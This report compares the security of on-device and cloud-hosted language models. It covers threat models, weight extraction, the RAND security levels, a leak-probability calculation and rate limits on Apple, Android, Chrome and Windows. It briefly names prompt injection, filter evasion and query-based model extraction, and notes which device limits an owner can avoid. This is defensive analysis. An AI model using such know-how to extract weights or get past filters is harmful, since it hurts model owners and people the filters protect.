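# Security of on-device language models on phones and laptops compared with cloud-hosted models

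## How language models run on phones and laptops

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, or an e-mail to summarise, it predicts which piece of text is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Most people first used these models through cloud services. The weights of a *cloud-hosted model* stay on servers in a company's data centre, and the user's phone or laptop only sends text over a network and displays the reply. Device makers now also put smaller models on the hardware they sell. The weights of an *on-device model* are stored on the user's phone or laptop, and the model runs there.

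The maker of an on-device model puts a copy of it on every device and relies on security protections to keep people from accessing the model's files, whereas a cloud provider gives users only the model's answers.

### Weights, tokens and inference

A language model's weights are the numbers set during training. Its architecture is the fixed plan for which numbers to multiply together. The weights and architecture make up the model, and anyone who has both can run it. Engineers also call the weights parameters, so a 3-billion-parameter model has three billion weights.

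A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces, often a word or part of a word, each with its own number. The tokenizer splits text into tokens and converts the model's output tokens back into text. Running a trained model on an input is called inference, and it has two stages. In *prefill*, the software passes all the prompt's tokens through the model's layers together. In *decode*, it produces the answer one token at a time. The model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. To avoid repeating work, the software keeps the intermediate values of earlier tokens in the KV cache.

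Running a language model on a phone or laptop takes few files. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which covers a very small model for phones and tablets, lists the model's deployment footprint as the weights, the tokenizer, the computation graph and the inference settings. The engine that runs these files is often public. Google engineers Chen and Iyengar (2025) explain in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* that LiteRT-LM, which runs the company's Gemini Nano model in the Chrome browser, is open source. A company can hope to keep little secret besides the weights.

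### Fitting a model into a phone

Weights are usually 16-bit numbers when training ends. Three billion of them take 6 GB, which leaves little room on a phone with 8 GB of working memory. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. In a common scheme, the software divides the weights into groups, keeps one scale factor *s* for each group, and replaces every weight *w* with a small whole number *q*, so that *w* ≈ *s* × *q*. Four bits allow sixteen values of *q*. If *s* is 0.05, a weight of 0.337 is stored as 7, and the phone computes with 0.35. At four bits each, the three billion weights fit in about 1.5 GB, plus a little for the scale factors.

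The rounding reduces accuracy, but developers recover some of the loss with quantization-aware training, which applies the same rounding during training so that the model adjusts to it. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits by 2026.

A model's size also limits its speed. To produce one token, the processor has to read every active weight from memory once, so a phone that reads 60 GB a second from memory can produce at most 40 tokens a second with a 1.5 GB model, however fast it does the arithmetic. A data centre can use one pass through the weights to serve a batch of requests from many customers.

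A phone has no room for a separate large model for every feature. Chen and Iyengar contrast conventional machine-learning models, typically megabytes in size, with language models of gigabytes. They describe the usual solution, in which several features share one base model and each feature has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the base model for one task. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a base-model matrix *W* of, say, 3,000 by 3,000 weights, LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* (3,000 by 16) and *A* (16 by 3,000), so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. The adapter then needs 96,000 numbers, about one per cent of the nine million in *W*. In LiteRT-LM, a single "engine" holds the base model, while each feature opens a "session" with its own adapter, history and KV cache. The software swaps these in and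 out much as an operating system switches between programs.

### One request, in the cloud and on a phone

When a user asks a typical cloud service to summarize a long e-mail, the app encrypts the text and sends it to the provider. A server there checks which account or app sent the request and whether that account or app is within its usage limits. It adds the provider's own instructions and may screen the text for forbidden content. The server then passes the text and instructions to a machine with the model's weights in memory, which runs prefill and decode and streams the answer back. The weights are never stored on the user's device. The provider sees every request and can refuse any of them, change the model overnight or close the account.

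On a recent Android phone, the same request can stay on the device. The app calls AICore, a system service that holds Gemini Nano, Google's family of small models for devices. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation, AICore runs safety checks on the input, applies the feature's settings, runs the base model with any adapter on the phone's accelerator, checks the output and returns the text to the app. AICore keeps no record of the input or the answer and has no direct internet access; a separate open-source component handles model downloads. The safety checks run on the user's phone rather than on the provider's machines, as they would with a cloud-hosted model.

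### Models that come with the operating system

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, relies on models of this kind. In June 2026, Apple presented the current, third generation of its Apple Foundation Models (AFM) as a family of five models custom-built with Google. Two of the five run on the user's device. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an outside account, reports that Apple distilled the five from unspecified Gemini models, meaning that it trained them on the Gemini models' outputs.

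AFM 3 Core is a dense model with 3 billion parameters, meaning it uses all of its weights to produce every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, too many to fit in a phone's working memory, and uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The full model stays in flash, the slower memory that holds a phone's files. When a prompt arrives, a small dense block processes it and selects a set of "experts", which are blocks of weights within the model's layers. The phone copies these into working memory and combines them with a large share of weights that are always active to form a dense model for the task. During a long answer, the model selects experts again from time to time. A standard mixture-of-experts model selects new experts for every token, but Apple rejected that design because flash is too slow to load them that often. The number of active parameters is fixed for each use. The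 new spoken voices, for example, use 1 billion.

These descriptions come from Apple, and there is little outside evidence. *Paging the Experts* (2026) tested a different model that loads its experts from flash storage as needed, and got it to produce text on one iPhone. The paper expressly does not claim that the method works across devices, or that the output is better than that of a smaller model held entirely in memory. The general idea can therefore work on a phone, but the figures for how well Apple's version performs come from Apple. Apple promised a technical report for later in the summer of 2026, but none seems to have appeared. The most recent one, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025), covers the previous generation.

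iOS 27 reached existing iPhones on 14 September, and 15 iPhone models can run Apple Intelligence while six can run Core Advanced, according to Tom's Guide's *Your phone may run iOS 27*. Core Advanced needs 12 GB of memory, as MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026) reported, and the ordinary iPhone 17 has 8 GB. Apple now includes the models in the system update on eligible devices and says they need up to 14 GB of storage on the better-equipped machines and up to 8 GB on the others. Apple is vague about how far it compresses the models, but the storage figures set a limit. Twenty billion weights at 16 bits each would fill 40 GB, so to fit within 14 GB they must average fewer than 5.6 bits each, and in practice fewer still, since other models share the space.

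On Android, Google distributes and updates Gemini Nano through AICore, and every app that calls the service uses the same copy. In April 2026, Google (2026) put its reach at over 140 million devices. The current generation, Gemini Nano 4, arrived that summer. Li's *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* names the Pixel 11 series and Samsung's Galaxy Z Flip8, Fold8 and Fold8 Ultra as the first devices to carry it. Older phones keep older versions, so an assessment of "Gemini Nano" covers several models. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, for example, lists the Pixel 9 with the second generation and the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 with the third.

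Nano 4 is proprietary, but Google built it on Gemma 4, a family of models whose weights are free to download under a permissive licence. Nano 4 Fast corresponds to Gemma 4 E2B and Nano 4 Full to Gemma 4 E4B, according to Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026). The "E" stands for effective parameters, about two billion and four billion respectively. Google mentions additional performance optimisations in the Nano versions but does not say how far the weights differ. This makes it hard to judge what a thief would gain by taking Nano 4 from a phone, since the public Gemma models may already be able to do much of what it does.

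Microsoft's counterpart is Phi Silica, a small language model for Copilot+ PCs, the class of Windows laptops with a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for the arithmetic such models require. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* describes it as part of Windows, used by the system's own features and by outside apps through the Windows AI APIs. A PC without the model can download it on request. Microsoft has since begun to offer Phi Silica in preview on graphics processors, including those in PCs outside the Copilot+ class. The model had 3.3 billion parameters when it was announced in 2024, according to VentureBeat, about as many as AFM 3 Core.

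### Models inside a browser

Chrome distributes Gemini Nano separately from Android, on laptops and other platforms. Chen and Iyengar call it the widest-reaching deployment of the model. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the download normally begins when a web page or other application first calls a browser AI function that depends on Nano, rather than when the browser is installed. Chrome then runs a short graphics test to estimate the machine's speed and downloads either a larger variant (about 4 billion parameters) or a smaller one (about 2 billion). Some weaker machines can run the model on the main processor, and the rest get no model.

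Chrome checks for a new base model whenever it starts and for new adapters every day. It downloads each new base model in full, because the weights can differ so much between versions that sending only the changes would save little. Each new base model also needs a new set of adapters. The old model keeps working until the new one is ready. If disk space runs low, Chrome deletes the model, even in the middle of a session, and does not download it again until an application requests it. Google can therefore replace the model on connected machines fairly quickly, but not as completely as on its own servers, because a laptop that stays offline keeps the old model.

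### Models inside a single app

A developer who wants a model that neither the operating system nor the browser offers has to deliver it with the app. Google's AI Edge Gallery, a free demonstration app for Android and iOS, runs Gemma 4 this way. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* lists about 1.3 GB for the quantized E2B and 2.5 GB for E4B. Android Authority had listed the same two models at 4.2 and 5.9 GB, so a model's name alone does not reliably indicate its file size on a phone. Google also offers developers a service that handles downloads, manages versions and matches models to hardware, and in July 2026 it released a build of E2B for the accelerator in its Pixel phones (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*). On Windows, Microsoft supports the same approach with Foundry Local, for open models, and Windows ML,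 for models that developers bring themselves.

Few developers have reason to ship a large model of their own, since each app would add gigabytes to the customer's download and compete for the same memory. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* makes this point about iOS, where apps can use the built-in model through Apple's framework. The security burden also differs, because Apple, Google and Microsoft control the system service around their models, while an app developer ships weights into an environment that another company designed and has to arrange any further protection alone.

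### Why products use both

On-device models work without a connection, keep the text on the device and cost the developer nothing per request, so they suit frequent, small jobs such as proofreading a message or summarising notifications. Their limits come from the hardware. Google lists token limits, device constraints and model capability as reasons to combine Gemini Nano with the cloud. It offers developers a tool that sends a request to its larger Gemini models when the local one is missing or unsupported.

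Apple divides the work in a similar way. The other three models in the AFM 3 family run on Private Cloud Compute, its server system for Apple Intelligence: AFM 3 Cloud for general work, ADM 3 Cloud for images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro for complex reasoning and tasks that involve operating other software. Cloud Pro runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres. Apple has not published a direct comparison between its phone and server models, so the size of the gap between them is unknown, though its choice of jobs for each suggests that the gap is large. Apple's graders compared the main server model with its predecessor, and AFM 3 Core with the 2025 on-device model, preferring AFM 3 Core on 45.6 per cent of text prompts and the older model on 23.3 per cent. Server capacity costs money, and Apple sets daily limits on features that rely on it, including the new Siri, image generation and some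 photo editing.

A single product can give users one model as a file on their device and access to another only over a network, so the developer has to put its material either on the device or on the server. Google advises developers of hybrid apps to keep sensitive system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) on the server.

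## Listing what is at stake and who could attack it

A threat model describes what someone wants to protect, who might attack it, and what each attacker can do. Engineers draw one up before choosing protections, because a measure that stops one attacker may do nothing against another. For a language model, it must cover both the company that trained the model and the person who uses it. They have different things to lose, and on a phone the user can also be the company's attacker.

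### What there is to lose

The **weights** matter most to the company that trained them. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that take models off devices, that a leak lets others benefit from the owner's spending on research and development. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research institute RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Phone models are far smaller and presumably cost much less to train.

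The weights' value to a thief also depends on what anyone can download for free. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A thief would probably gain more from Apple's AFM 3 models, which have no known public counterpart, than from Gemini Nano 4, which has a public relative in Gemma 4. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its 2024 work, says that weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind a model. That may apply to AFM 3 Core Advanced, which loads experts from flash in an unusual way.

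Leaked weights can also harm users, though less directly. The thief gains white-box access, meaning they can read the model's weights and internal values. This makes it easier to design inputs that fool the model or to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

**Adapters** are much smaller than base models, but an adapter may contain more of one developer's own work, such as training on private examples of customer letters. If someone steals it, the loss falls on that developer rather than on the maker of the base model. A stolen adapter loses much of its value when the maker moves to a new base model.

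**System prompts and filters** belong to whoever built the feature. A leaked prompt may only embarrass the developer or help a rival. Losing control of a filter is worse, because an attacker who can run it privately can remove it or try inputs until one gets through. This may harm people who have never used the product, such as the target of a harassing message that the filter would have blocked.

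**Correct behaviour** matters most to the user. An attacker who changes the model or its input could make it leave a warning out of a summary or recommend the wrong link. Speed and battery life are also at stake, because some attacks on phone models increase energy use and delay without making the answers less accurate.

**User data** includes the messages and documents that a person gives the model, the model's answers, and the intermediate values in the KV cache. A breach harms the user and the people who wrote to them.

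The person holding the phone could steal the weights, adapters, prompts and filters, but is also the likely victim of attacks on correct behaviour and user data. Defence research has favoured the model's owner. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that about a quarter of the attack papers, but half of the defence papers, concerned intellectual property. Roughly a third of the attack papers dealt with inputs designed to make a model err, but the reviewers found no paper on defending against such inputs.

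### Three kinds of attacker on a phone

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, published in July, sort attackers on mobile AI by the point at which they interfere. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey, and Nayan and colleagues use it too.)

An **input-level** attacker controls what goes into the model but does not alter the model or the phone. For example, a stranger could send a text message worded so that the phone's summariser misreports it. This is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a document, message or web page as an instruction. Huang and colleagues regard control over inputs as a strong assumption, because users normally decide what their phones process. Their view is reasonable for an app that identifies skin conditions from the user's own photographs, but much less so for a language model that reads e-mail, because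 anyone who knows the address can supply the input. They also say in their survey that research has concentrated on image classification and has hardly examined language models on phones.

A **model-level** attacker accesses the stored model. Someone might install a translation app on their own phone, copy its files to a computer and search them for the model. They could then use the weights themselves, or alter them and distribute the modified app. Huang and colleagues consider this attacker more practical, because the developer has delivered the model to every customer.

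An **execution-level** attacker watches or interferes while the model runs. Even if the translation app keeps its model encrypted, the phone has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, and an attacker who controls the phone can inspect the app's memory at that moment. Other attackers use a side channel, an indirect signal such as timing or power consumption that reveals secret data. Huang and colleagues call these attacks practical on the attacker's own phone but much harder on someone else's phone or behind hardware isolation.

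Accessing a model file is easier than recovering a usable model from it. Developers may use their own encryption or an unusual file format, and an attacker who cannot reconstruct the whole model may gain little.

Nayan and colleagues give the example of a determined attacker who faces a series of such obstacles in a health app on an Android phone. She unpacks the app and finds that the developer has encrypted the model. She runs the app to catch the model in memory, but it runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated by hardware, whose memory the main operating system cannot read. She then looks for patterns that leak through side channels, but the developer has scrambled them. Finally, she sends the model chosen inputs and trains a substitute on its answers, which the developer tries to prevent by making the answers misleading.

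For that last attempt she needs only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. It is still model extraction, which covers reproducing a model's behaviour as well as obtaining its weights. Huang and colleagues have no separate category for it, because their input-level attacker wants the model to misbehave and the theft methods they list all use files, memory or side channels. A threat model for language models should therefore add a query-only attacker, particularly if it compares phones with the cloud, where outsiders usually have only query access.

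### The person who owns the phone

The *device-owner attacker* lawfully holds the device and uses their full control of it against the model's owner. This could be a hobbyist, a security researcher, or an engineer at a rival company who bought the phone in a shop. They can act as both a model-level and an execution-level attacker on their own phone.

A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that its owner controls from the parts that others control. A cloud provider can draw this boundary around its data centre, so that the customer is outside and only their requests cross it. With an on-device model, the weights, the filter and the software that runs them are all on the customer's side. Huang and colleagues write that shipping a model moves it "outside the developer-controlled boundary".

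Phone makers also restrict what owners can do on their own devices. The operating system keeps ordinary users out of system files, so an iPhone's owner does not have full control until they find a way past its protections. The owner of a Windows laptop normally has administrator rights from the start. In either case, an owner who attacks their own device can work offline for months, decline updates that would fix a flaw, and buy another device if they ruin the first. Their failed attempts may also go unnoticed.

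An attacker who steals someone's phone or gets a malicious app onto it has little reason to take the model's weights, since the same weights are on any phone of the same kind in the shops. The reason to attack a particular person's phone is to get that person's data or to change what the model tells them.

### What protects weights in a data centre

Cloud-hosted weights can be stolen. Drawing on interviews with about thirty experts, RAND identified 38 ways to get at a company's weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand a more capable class of attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the attacker definitions in full.

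| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Guarded data centres, access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but inside access | Software interfaces that resist copying, limits on queries per credential, two independent layers of security |
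| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, plus state powers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state powers | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

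The experts were particularly worried about insiders. An employee may already have permission to use the weights, and SL2 does not cover this threat. SL3 therefore reduces the number of people with access and requires them to use software that runs the model without giving them the file. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary or unworkable.

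Frontier models take up terabytes, which makes it easier for defenders to notice or slow down the transfer of a stolen copy. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to transfer, while a 1.5 GB phone model takes 25 minutes. Some of RAND's experts thought limits on output were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

Companies do not publish the details of their security, so it is hard to say how well they meet these levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If so, a capable state could probably steal weights from many of them, and some might be vulnerable to their own staff.

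In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that companies can now build an SL5 data centre with proven technology. It would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use, so an ordinary commercial chatbot is unlikely to get this protection soon. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that important defences against advanced state attackers remain underfunded.

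An on-device model inevitably fails SL2's storage rule, because its weights are stored on users' devices. This is not necessarily negligent, since RAND's levels are for models whose weights are critical to secure. A company may decide that a small phone model is not one of them, but it should decide this before shipping. The company also keeps the original weights on its own servers, often at higher precision than the phone version, so the potential attackers include people who might steal from the data centre as well as device owners.

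### Why one extraction is enough

RAND warns that a single, less secure copy of the weights can undo the protection of all the others. A model on millions of phones is an extreme case. Every phone with the same version has the same weights, so anyone who extracts them from one phone has them for all. Giving each phone its own encryption key does not help once an attacker has the decrypted weights, because every phone decrypts its copy to the same weights. The maker can ship a new model, but the leaked one will keep working for whoever has it. The exposure may also extend across products. Nayan and colleagues cite a case in which more than 80 apps used the same model.

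A short calculation shows how demanding this is. Let *p* be the chance that, while the model is in use, someone extracts the weights from a given device and passes them on. The chance that this does not happen on that device is 1 − *p*. If *N* devices are independent of one another, the chance that it happens on none of them is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

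For small *p* this is very close to 1 − e^(−*Np*), where *Np* is the expected number of leaks.

If a model is on *N* = 200 million devices, somewhat more than Google's figure of 140 million for Gemini Nano, the risk of a leak depends on *p*, the chance that any one device leaks the model. If *p* is one in a billion, the expected number of leaks, *Np*, is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent. If *p* is one in a million, the expected number is 200, and at least one leak is practically certain. To keep the chance of any leak below 1 per cent, the maker would need a *p* of less than about one in 20 billion.

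The assumption of independence is crude, mainly because phones share software and therefore flaws. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the protection is sound and a 10 per cent chance that it has a flaw which one owner in 100,000 will exploit. The average *p* is again one in a million, and the formula again gives near certainty of a leak, but the real chance is 10 per cent. If the flaw exists, about 2,000 people will extract the weights. In this case, the number of phones matters much less than whether anyone finds a flaw that works on all of them.

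Owners also differ in skill, equipment and motive, and almost none will ever try an attack. The value of *p* changes as attackers publish methods and makers issue updates, which some phones never receive. And since phones carry different versions of Nano, *N* for any one version is smaller than the total. The formula cannot forecast a leak without a measured value of *p*, but it shows why it is not enough for a leak to be very unlikely on any one phone.

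A cloud provider can reduce both *N* and *p* by keeping fewer copies and guarding each more closely. Its *p* for each copy may still be far higher than a phone's, because capable attackers concentrate on those few copies. The maker of an on-device model can try to reduce *p*, but it wants *N* to be as large as possible.

### Assets and attackers side by side

In the table below, "outsider" combines the input-level and query-only attackers, and "device owner" combines model-level and execution-level access. "Intruder" means a thief or malicious app on another person's device. The last column covers insiders, criminals and states that get into the company's systems.

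| Asset | Outsider who can only send inputs | Device owner | Intruder on a user's device | Attacker inside the company's systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | **Device and cloud:** can imitate behaviour from answers | **Device:** can try to extract them directly. **Cloud:** has queries only | **Device:** could try, but has an easier target in their own phone. **Cloud:** finds no weights there | **Device:** can steal the maker's original. **Cloud:** can steal the only copies |
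| Adapters | **Device and cloud:** can imitate the specialised behaviour | **Device:** can try to extract them with the base model. **Cloud:** has queries only | **Device:** same position as for weights. **Cloud:** finds none there | **Device and cloud:** can steal the stored originals |
| System prompts and filters | **Device and cloud:** can try to draw out the prompt or get past the filter | **Device:** can try to read, alter or remove them. **Cloud:** can only probe those on the server | **Device:** may alter them for that user. **Cloud:** cannot reach those on the server | **Device:** can alter the next update. **Cloud:** can alter the live service |
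| Correct behaviour | **Device and cloud:** can mislead the model with hostile text | **Device:** can alter their own copy. **Cloud:** cannot alter the model | **Device:** may tamper with that user's model. **Cloud:** may alter what the app sends or displays | **Device:** can reach many users through an update. **Cloud:** can reach all users at once |
| User data | **Device and cloud:** may trick the model into revealing it | **Device and cloud:** already has their own | **Device and cloud:** may read that user's text on the device | **Device:** finds little if the text stays on the phone. **Cloud:** may reach many users' requests |

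## Working out who can query the model and how often

An attacker who can only send inputs learns about a model from its answers, so the number of answers they can get matters. Their *query budget* is the number of queries they can make in a given time before a limit, a cost or a ban stops them. For a cloud-hosted model, the provider sets this budget on its own servers. For an on-device model, the operating system or browser decides which programs may call the model, and hardware speed largely determines how often they can call it.

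### Gates in front of a cloud-hosted model

A typical commercial service checks the account, the usage limits and the content of each request, and charges for the tokens or counts them against a subscription. It usually identifies the account by a secret key that the app sends, and it may limit both the rate of requests and their daily total. The provider also logs each request and can ban the account if it finds abuse in the logs. Someone running a distillation campaign can open many accounts, but the same company will have records of them all.

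Apple's Private Cloud Compute has most of these gates, starting with restrictions on which developers may use it. According to Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute*, developers must belong to the App Store's programme for small businesses, have fewer than two million first-time downloads, and hold an entitlement, a permission that Apple assigns to their account. A developer who outgrows these limits has six months to move to another model. In *I did well on iOS a decade ago*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer with 180,000 downloads in the past year complained that they were ineligible because of their success before 2015.

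Apple doesn't charge these developers for tokens. They also don't need an API key, because the operating system identifies the user through iCloud. Each user has a daily limit, which is higher for subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage plan.

Developers have learned the approximate limit by reaching it. A developer who posts as vocaro described two runs in *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*. In the first, Apple's service stopped answering after 786 requests in a day. The rate of requests did not seem to be the cause, since the count carried over a restart of the program and a pause of almost five hours. In the second, which averaged 65 requests a minute, the thousandth attempt failed. Another developer, using the release version of macOS 27, made about 450 requests before the service refused more, and could use it again the next morning. An Apple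 engineer told vocaro that a server may take its current load and the length of requests into account, so the limit may not be fixed.

Apple says it never stores the data that users send to Private Cloud Compute, so it cannot use the common safeguard of searching old prompts for signs that someone is copying the model. However, its usage terms for Apple Intelligence allow it to throttle or suspend excessive or automated use, judged by volume, frequency, the complexity of requests and patterns of use. A cloud provider can therefore enforce a limit without keeping users' text, but it loses evidence that would help it recognise a distillation campaign.

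A provider can also check which program is making the request. Google offers Firebase App Check for apps that send requests to its cloud models. It relies on attestation, which is signed evidence that a request comes from the genuine app. This makes it harder to query the model from a script using credentials copied from the app.

### Apple's on-device model

Apps call Apple's on-device model through the company's Foundation Models framework and do not have to meet the conditions for the cloud model. Ziqiao Chen, an engineer in Apple's developer relations group, told the developer with the old downloads that use of the on-device model "doesn't have any limit".

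That is true of an app open on the screen but not of one running in the background. In an earlier thread, *Rate limit exceeded when using Foundation Model framework*, Chen quoted a colleague's explanation that the limit applies when the device is on battery and the app is in the background. Some developers have hit a stricter limit. In *Overly strict foundation model rate limit when used in app extension*, a developer building an extension for Safari, Apple's browser, reported hitting the limit after four requests spaced 30 seconds apart. The developer later reported hitting it on mains power too, which does not fit the rule Chen quoted.

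The system can also slow or delay requests when the device gets hot. An Apple engineer wrote in *On Performance & Backgrounding* that the operating system manages requests according to such conditions, and that no permission or setting lets developers influence this.

Macs restrict how often the on-device model can be queried less than iPhones do. According to Apple's *Errors*, a reference page for Python programmers, rate limits do not apply to the on-device model on macOS, and Apple's Python kit sets no limit on simultaneous requests. In *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a summary of Apple's advice to developers, iOS engineer Divya Ravi wrote more cautiously that Macs have no rate limit in the foreground but that background requests may meet one when the system is busy.

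Apple supplies tools for automated queries. In the company's *Build AI-powered scripts with the fm CLI and Python SDK* (2026), an engineer demonstrated `fm`, a macOS 27 command that lets scripts send prompts to the on-device model without an API key. The command can also call the cloud model, but the engineer noted that the cloud model has usage limits, while the on-device model is always available. Independent programmers had already built a similar tool, apfel, which offers Apple's on-device model both as a command and as a small web server on the user's Mac.

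The restraints on a Mac owner are mostly contractual. In its developer agreement, Apple (2025) allows adapters only for purposes that its acceptable-use requirements permit. A clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* requires anyone who uses the framework to follow those requirements and maintain reasonable guardrails. The legal notice for `fm` prohibits programmatic use of Apple's models unless Apple has expressly permitted it. What this covers is unclear, because Apple presents the command as a tool for scripts. `fm` can also run a local server that other programs can call, which led one developer to ask about the restriction in *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*

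### Gemini Nano on Android

Google is stricter on Android. Third-party apps reach Gemini Nano through the GenAI interfaces of ML Kit, Google's machine-learning toolkit for developers. An app can run the model only while it is the top app on the screen. AICore rejects other requests, including those from a "foreground service", a task that Android otherwise lets continue after the user switches to another app.

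AICore also applies two quotas to each app. If an app makes too many requests in a short period, AICore returns a "busy" error and the app has to wait. The other quota covers a longer period, such as a day, and its error message refers to battery use. Google's overview does not give the size of either quota. Because the quotas are per app, they do not directly cap a phone's total output, although only one app can be the top foreground app at a time.

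The published summary of a talk at AI Engineer (2026), a developer conference, describes the scheduling behind these rules. AICore queues work from different apps, gives priority to the app in use, and attributes battery consumption to the app responsible. The speaker compared this with GPS and Wi-Fi, whose battery drain users accept when they find a feature useful.

### Gemini Nano in Chrome

In Chrome, web pages can call the model. Browser extensions gained access to the Prompt API, an interface for free-form prompts to Gemini Nano, in Chrome 138, and Google released it to all websites with Chrome 148 on 5 May 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *Google ships Chrome Prompt API embedding Gemini Nano despite formal opposition* (2026), Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple's browser team had objected, in Mozilla's case partly because it thought the feature would harm the web's neutrality.

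Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) sets out the main restrictions. The page in the browser tab can use the model, and so can frames within it from the same site. A frame from another site, such as an advertisement, needs the main page's permission. A page can start the model download only after the user interacts with the page, for example by clicking. Once Chrome has the model, every page shares it, according to the developer blog *You can finally use the new Prompt API*. Google asks developers to acknowledge its policy on prohibited uses, but its guide mentions no daily quota. The guide's "quota exceeded" error concerns the length of a single conversation.

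These rules allow an attacker to get answers from machines they do not own. A popular website could send its own prompts to the model on each visitor's laptop and collect the results, so more visitors would allow it to make more queries. Chrome runs the model only on computers with at least 22 GB of free disk space and either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of memory or 16 GB of ordinary memory and four processor cores. The interface does not yet work in Chrome on phones. Administrators of employer-managed computers can switch the feature off, and Chrome then deletes the model.

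### Phi Silica on Windows

Phi Silica is a "limited access feature", so Microsoft approves developers individually, and each must fill in a form to request an unlock token. The app must also declare that it uses the system's AI models and have a package identity, which Windows uses to recognise it as a particular installed app.

Of the four on-device systems, this comes closest to a cloud provider's account check, because Microsoft knows which developers have asked for access and can refuse some of them. But it decides before the app runs, and its published guidance on Phi Silica does not describe a quota on later requests. Microsoft does warn that Windows may temporarily unload the model when memory runs short, but this slows the next request only because the system has to reload the model.

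### Which limits would stop the device's owner

Vendors designed many of these limits to save power or keep the device responsive. They can still hinder an attacker, but a device owner can avoid some of them without breaking any protection.

| Limit | Main purpose | Who enforces it | Effect on a determined device owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's limit on background requests | Saving battery and keeping the device responsive | The operating system | Little: they can keep the app on the screen or use a Mac |
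| Android's foreground rule | Probably the same | AICore, on the phone | Little: they can leave the app open |
| Android's quotas for each app | Saving battery, at least for the longer quota | AICore, on the phone | Slows each app unless the owner can alter the system |
| Chrome's rules for frames | Keeping embedded content from using the model without permission | The browser | None: they can open a page of their own |
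| Microsoft's unlock token | Controlling which developers have access | Microsoft issues it and Windows checks it | They need approval, or an approved app that accepts their prompts |
| Content filters | Blocking harmful text | Software on the device | Apply to every request unless the owner alters the system |
| Developer agreements | Preventing misuse | The vendor, under contract law | Little unless the vendor learns of the breach |
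| Apple's daily cloud limit | Sharing server capacity and restraining excessive use | Apple's servers | Stops them until the limit resets |

The device enforces most of these limits, so they lie on the owner's side of the trust boundary, though a phone's owner has to get past the operating system to change them. The owner of a cloud account cannot get more answers by altering their own phone, because the model and the provider's controls are not on it. In vocaro's tests, the Mac appeared to save a record that the service had refused a request, then reject the next ones without contacting the service again. Deleting that record would presumably gain the owner nothing, since Apple could refuse again.

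Vendors also have little chance of noticing heavy use of an on-device model. Google says AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers after processing them, and Microsoft says Phi Silica's inputs and outputs stay on the PC. Neither statement rules out telemetry that counts requests without including their text. An app's developer could keep fuller records, but these would not help if the attacker wrote the app. Apple's usage terms allow it to cut off automated or excessive use of Apple Intelligence, but it would need some way to detect that use on a particular Mac. Keeping prompts off the vendor's servers protects the user's privacy but also hides misuse that a cloud provider would look for in its logs.

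### Calculating a query budget

A rough calculation shows how many answers these rules leave within reach. If a device needs *a* seconds to process a prompt and *b* seconds to write the answer, it can answer

86,400 / (*a* + *b*)

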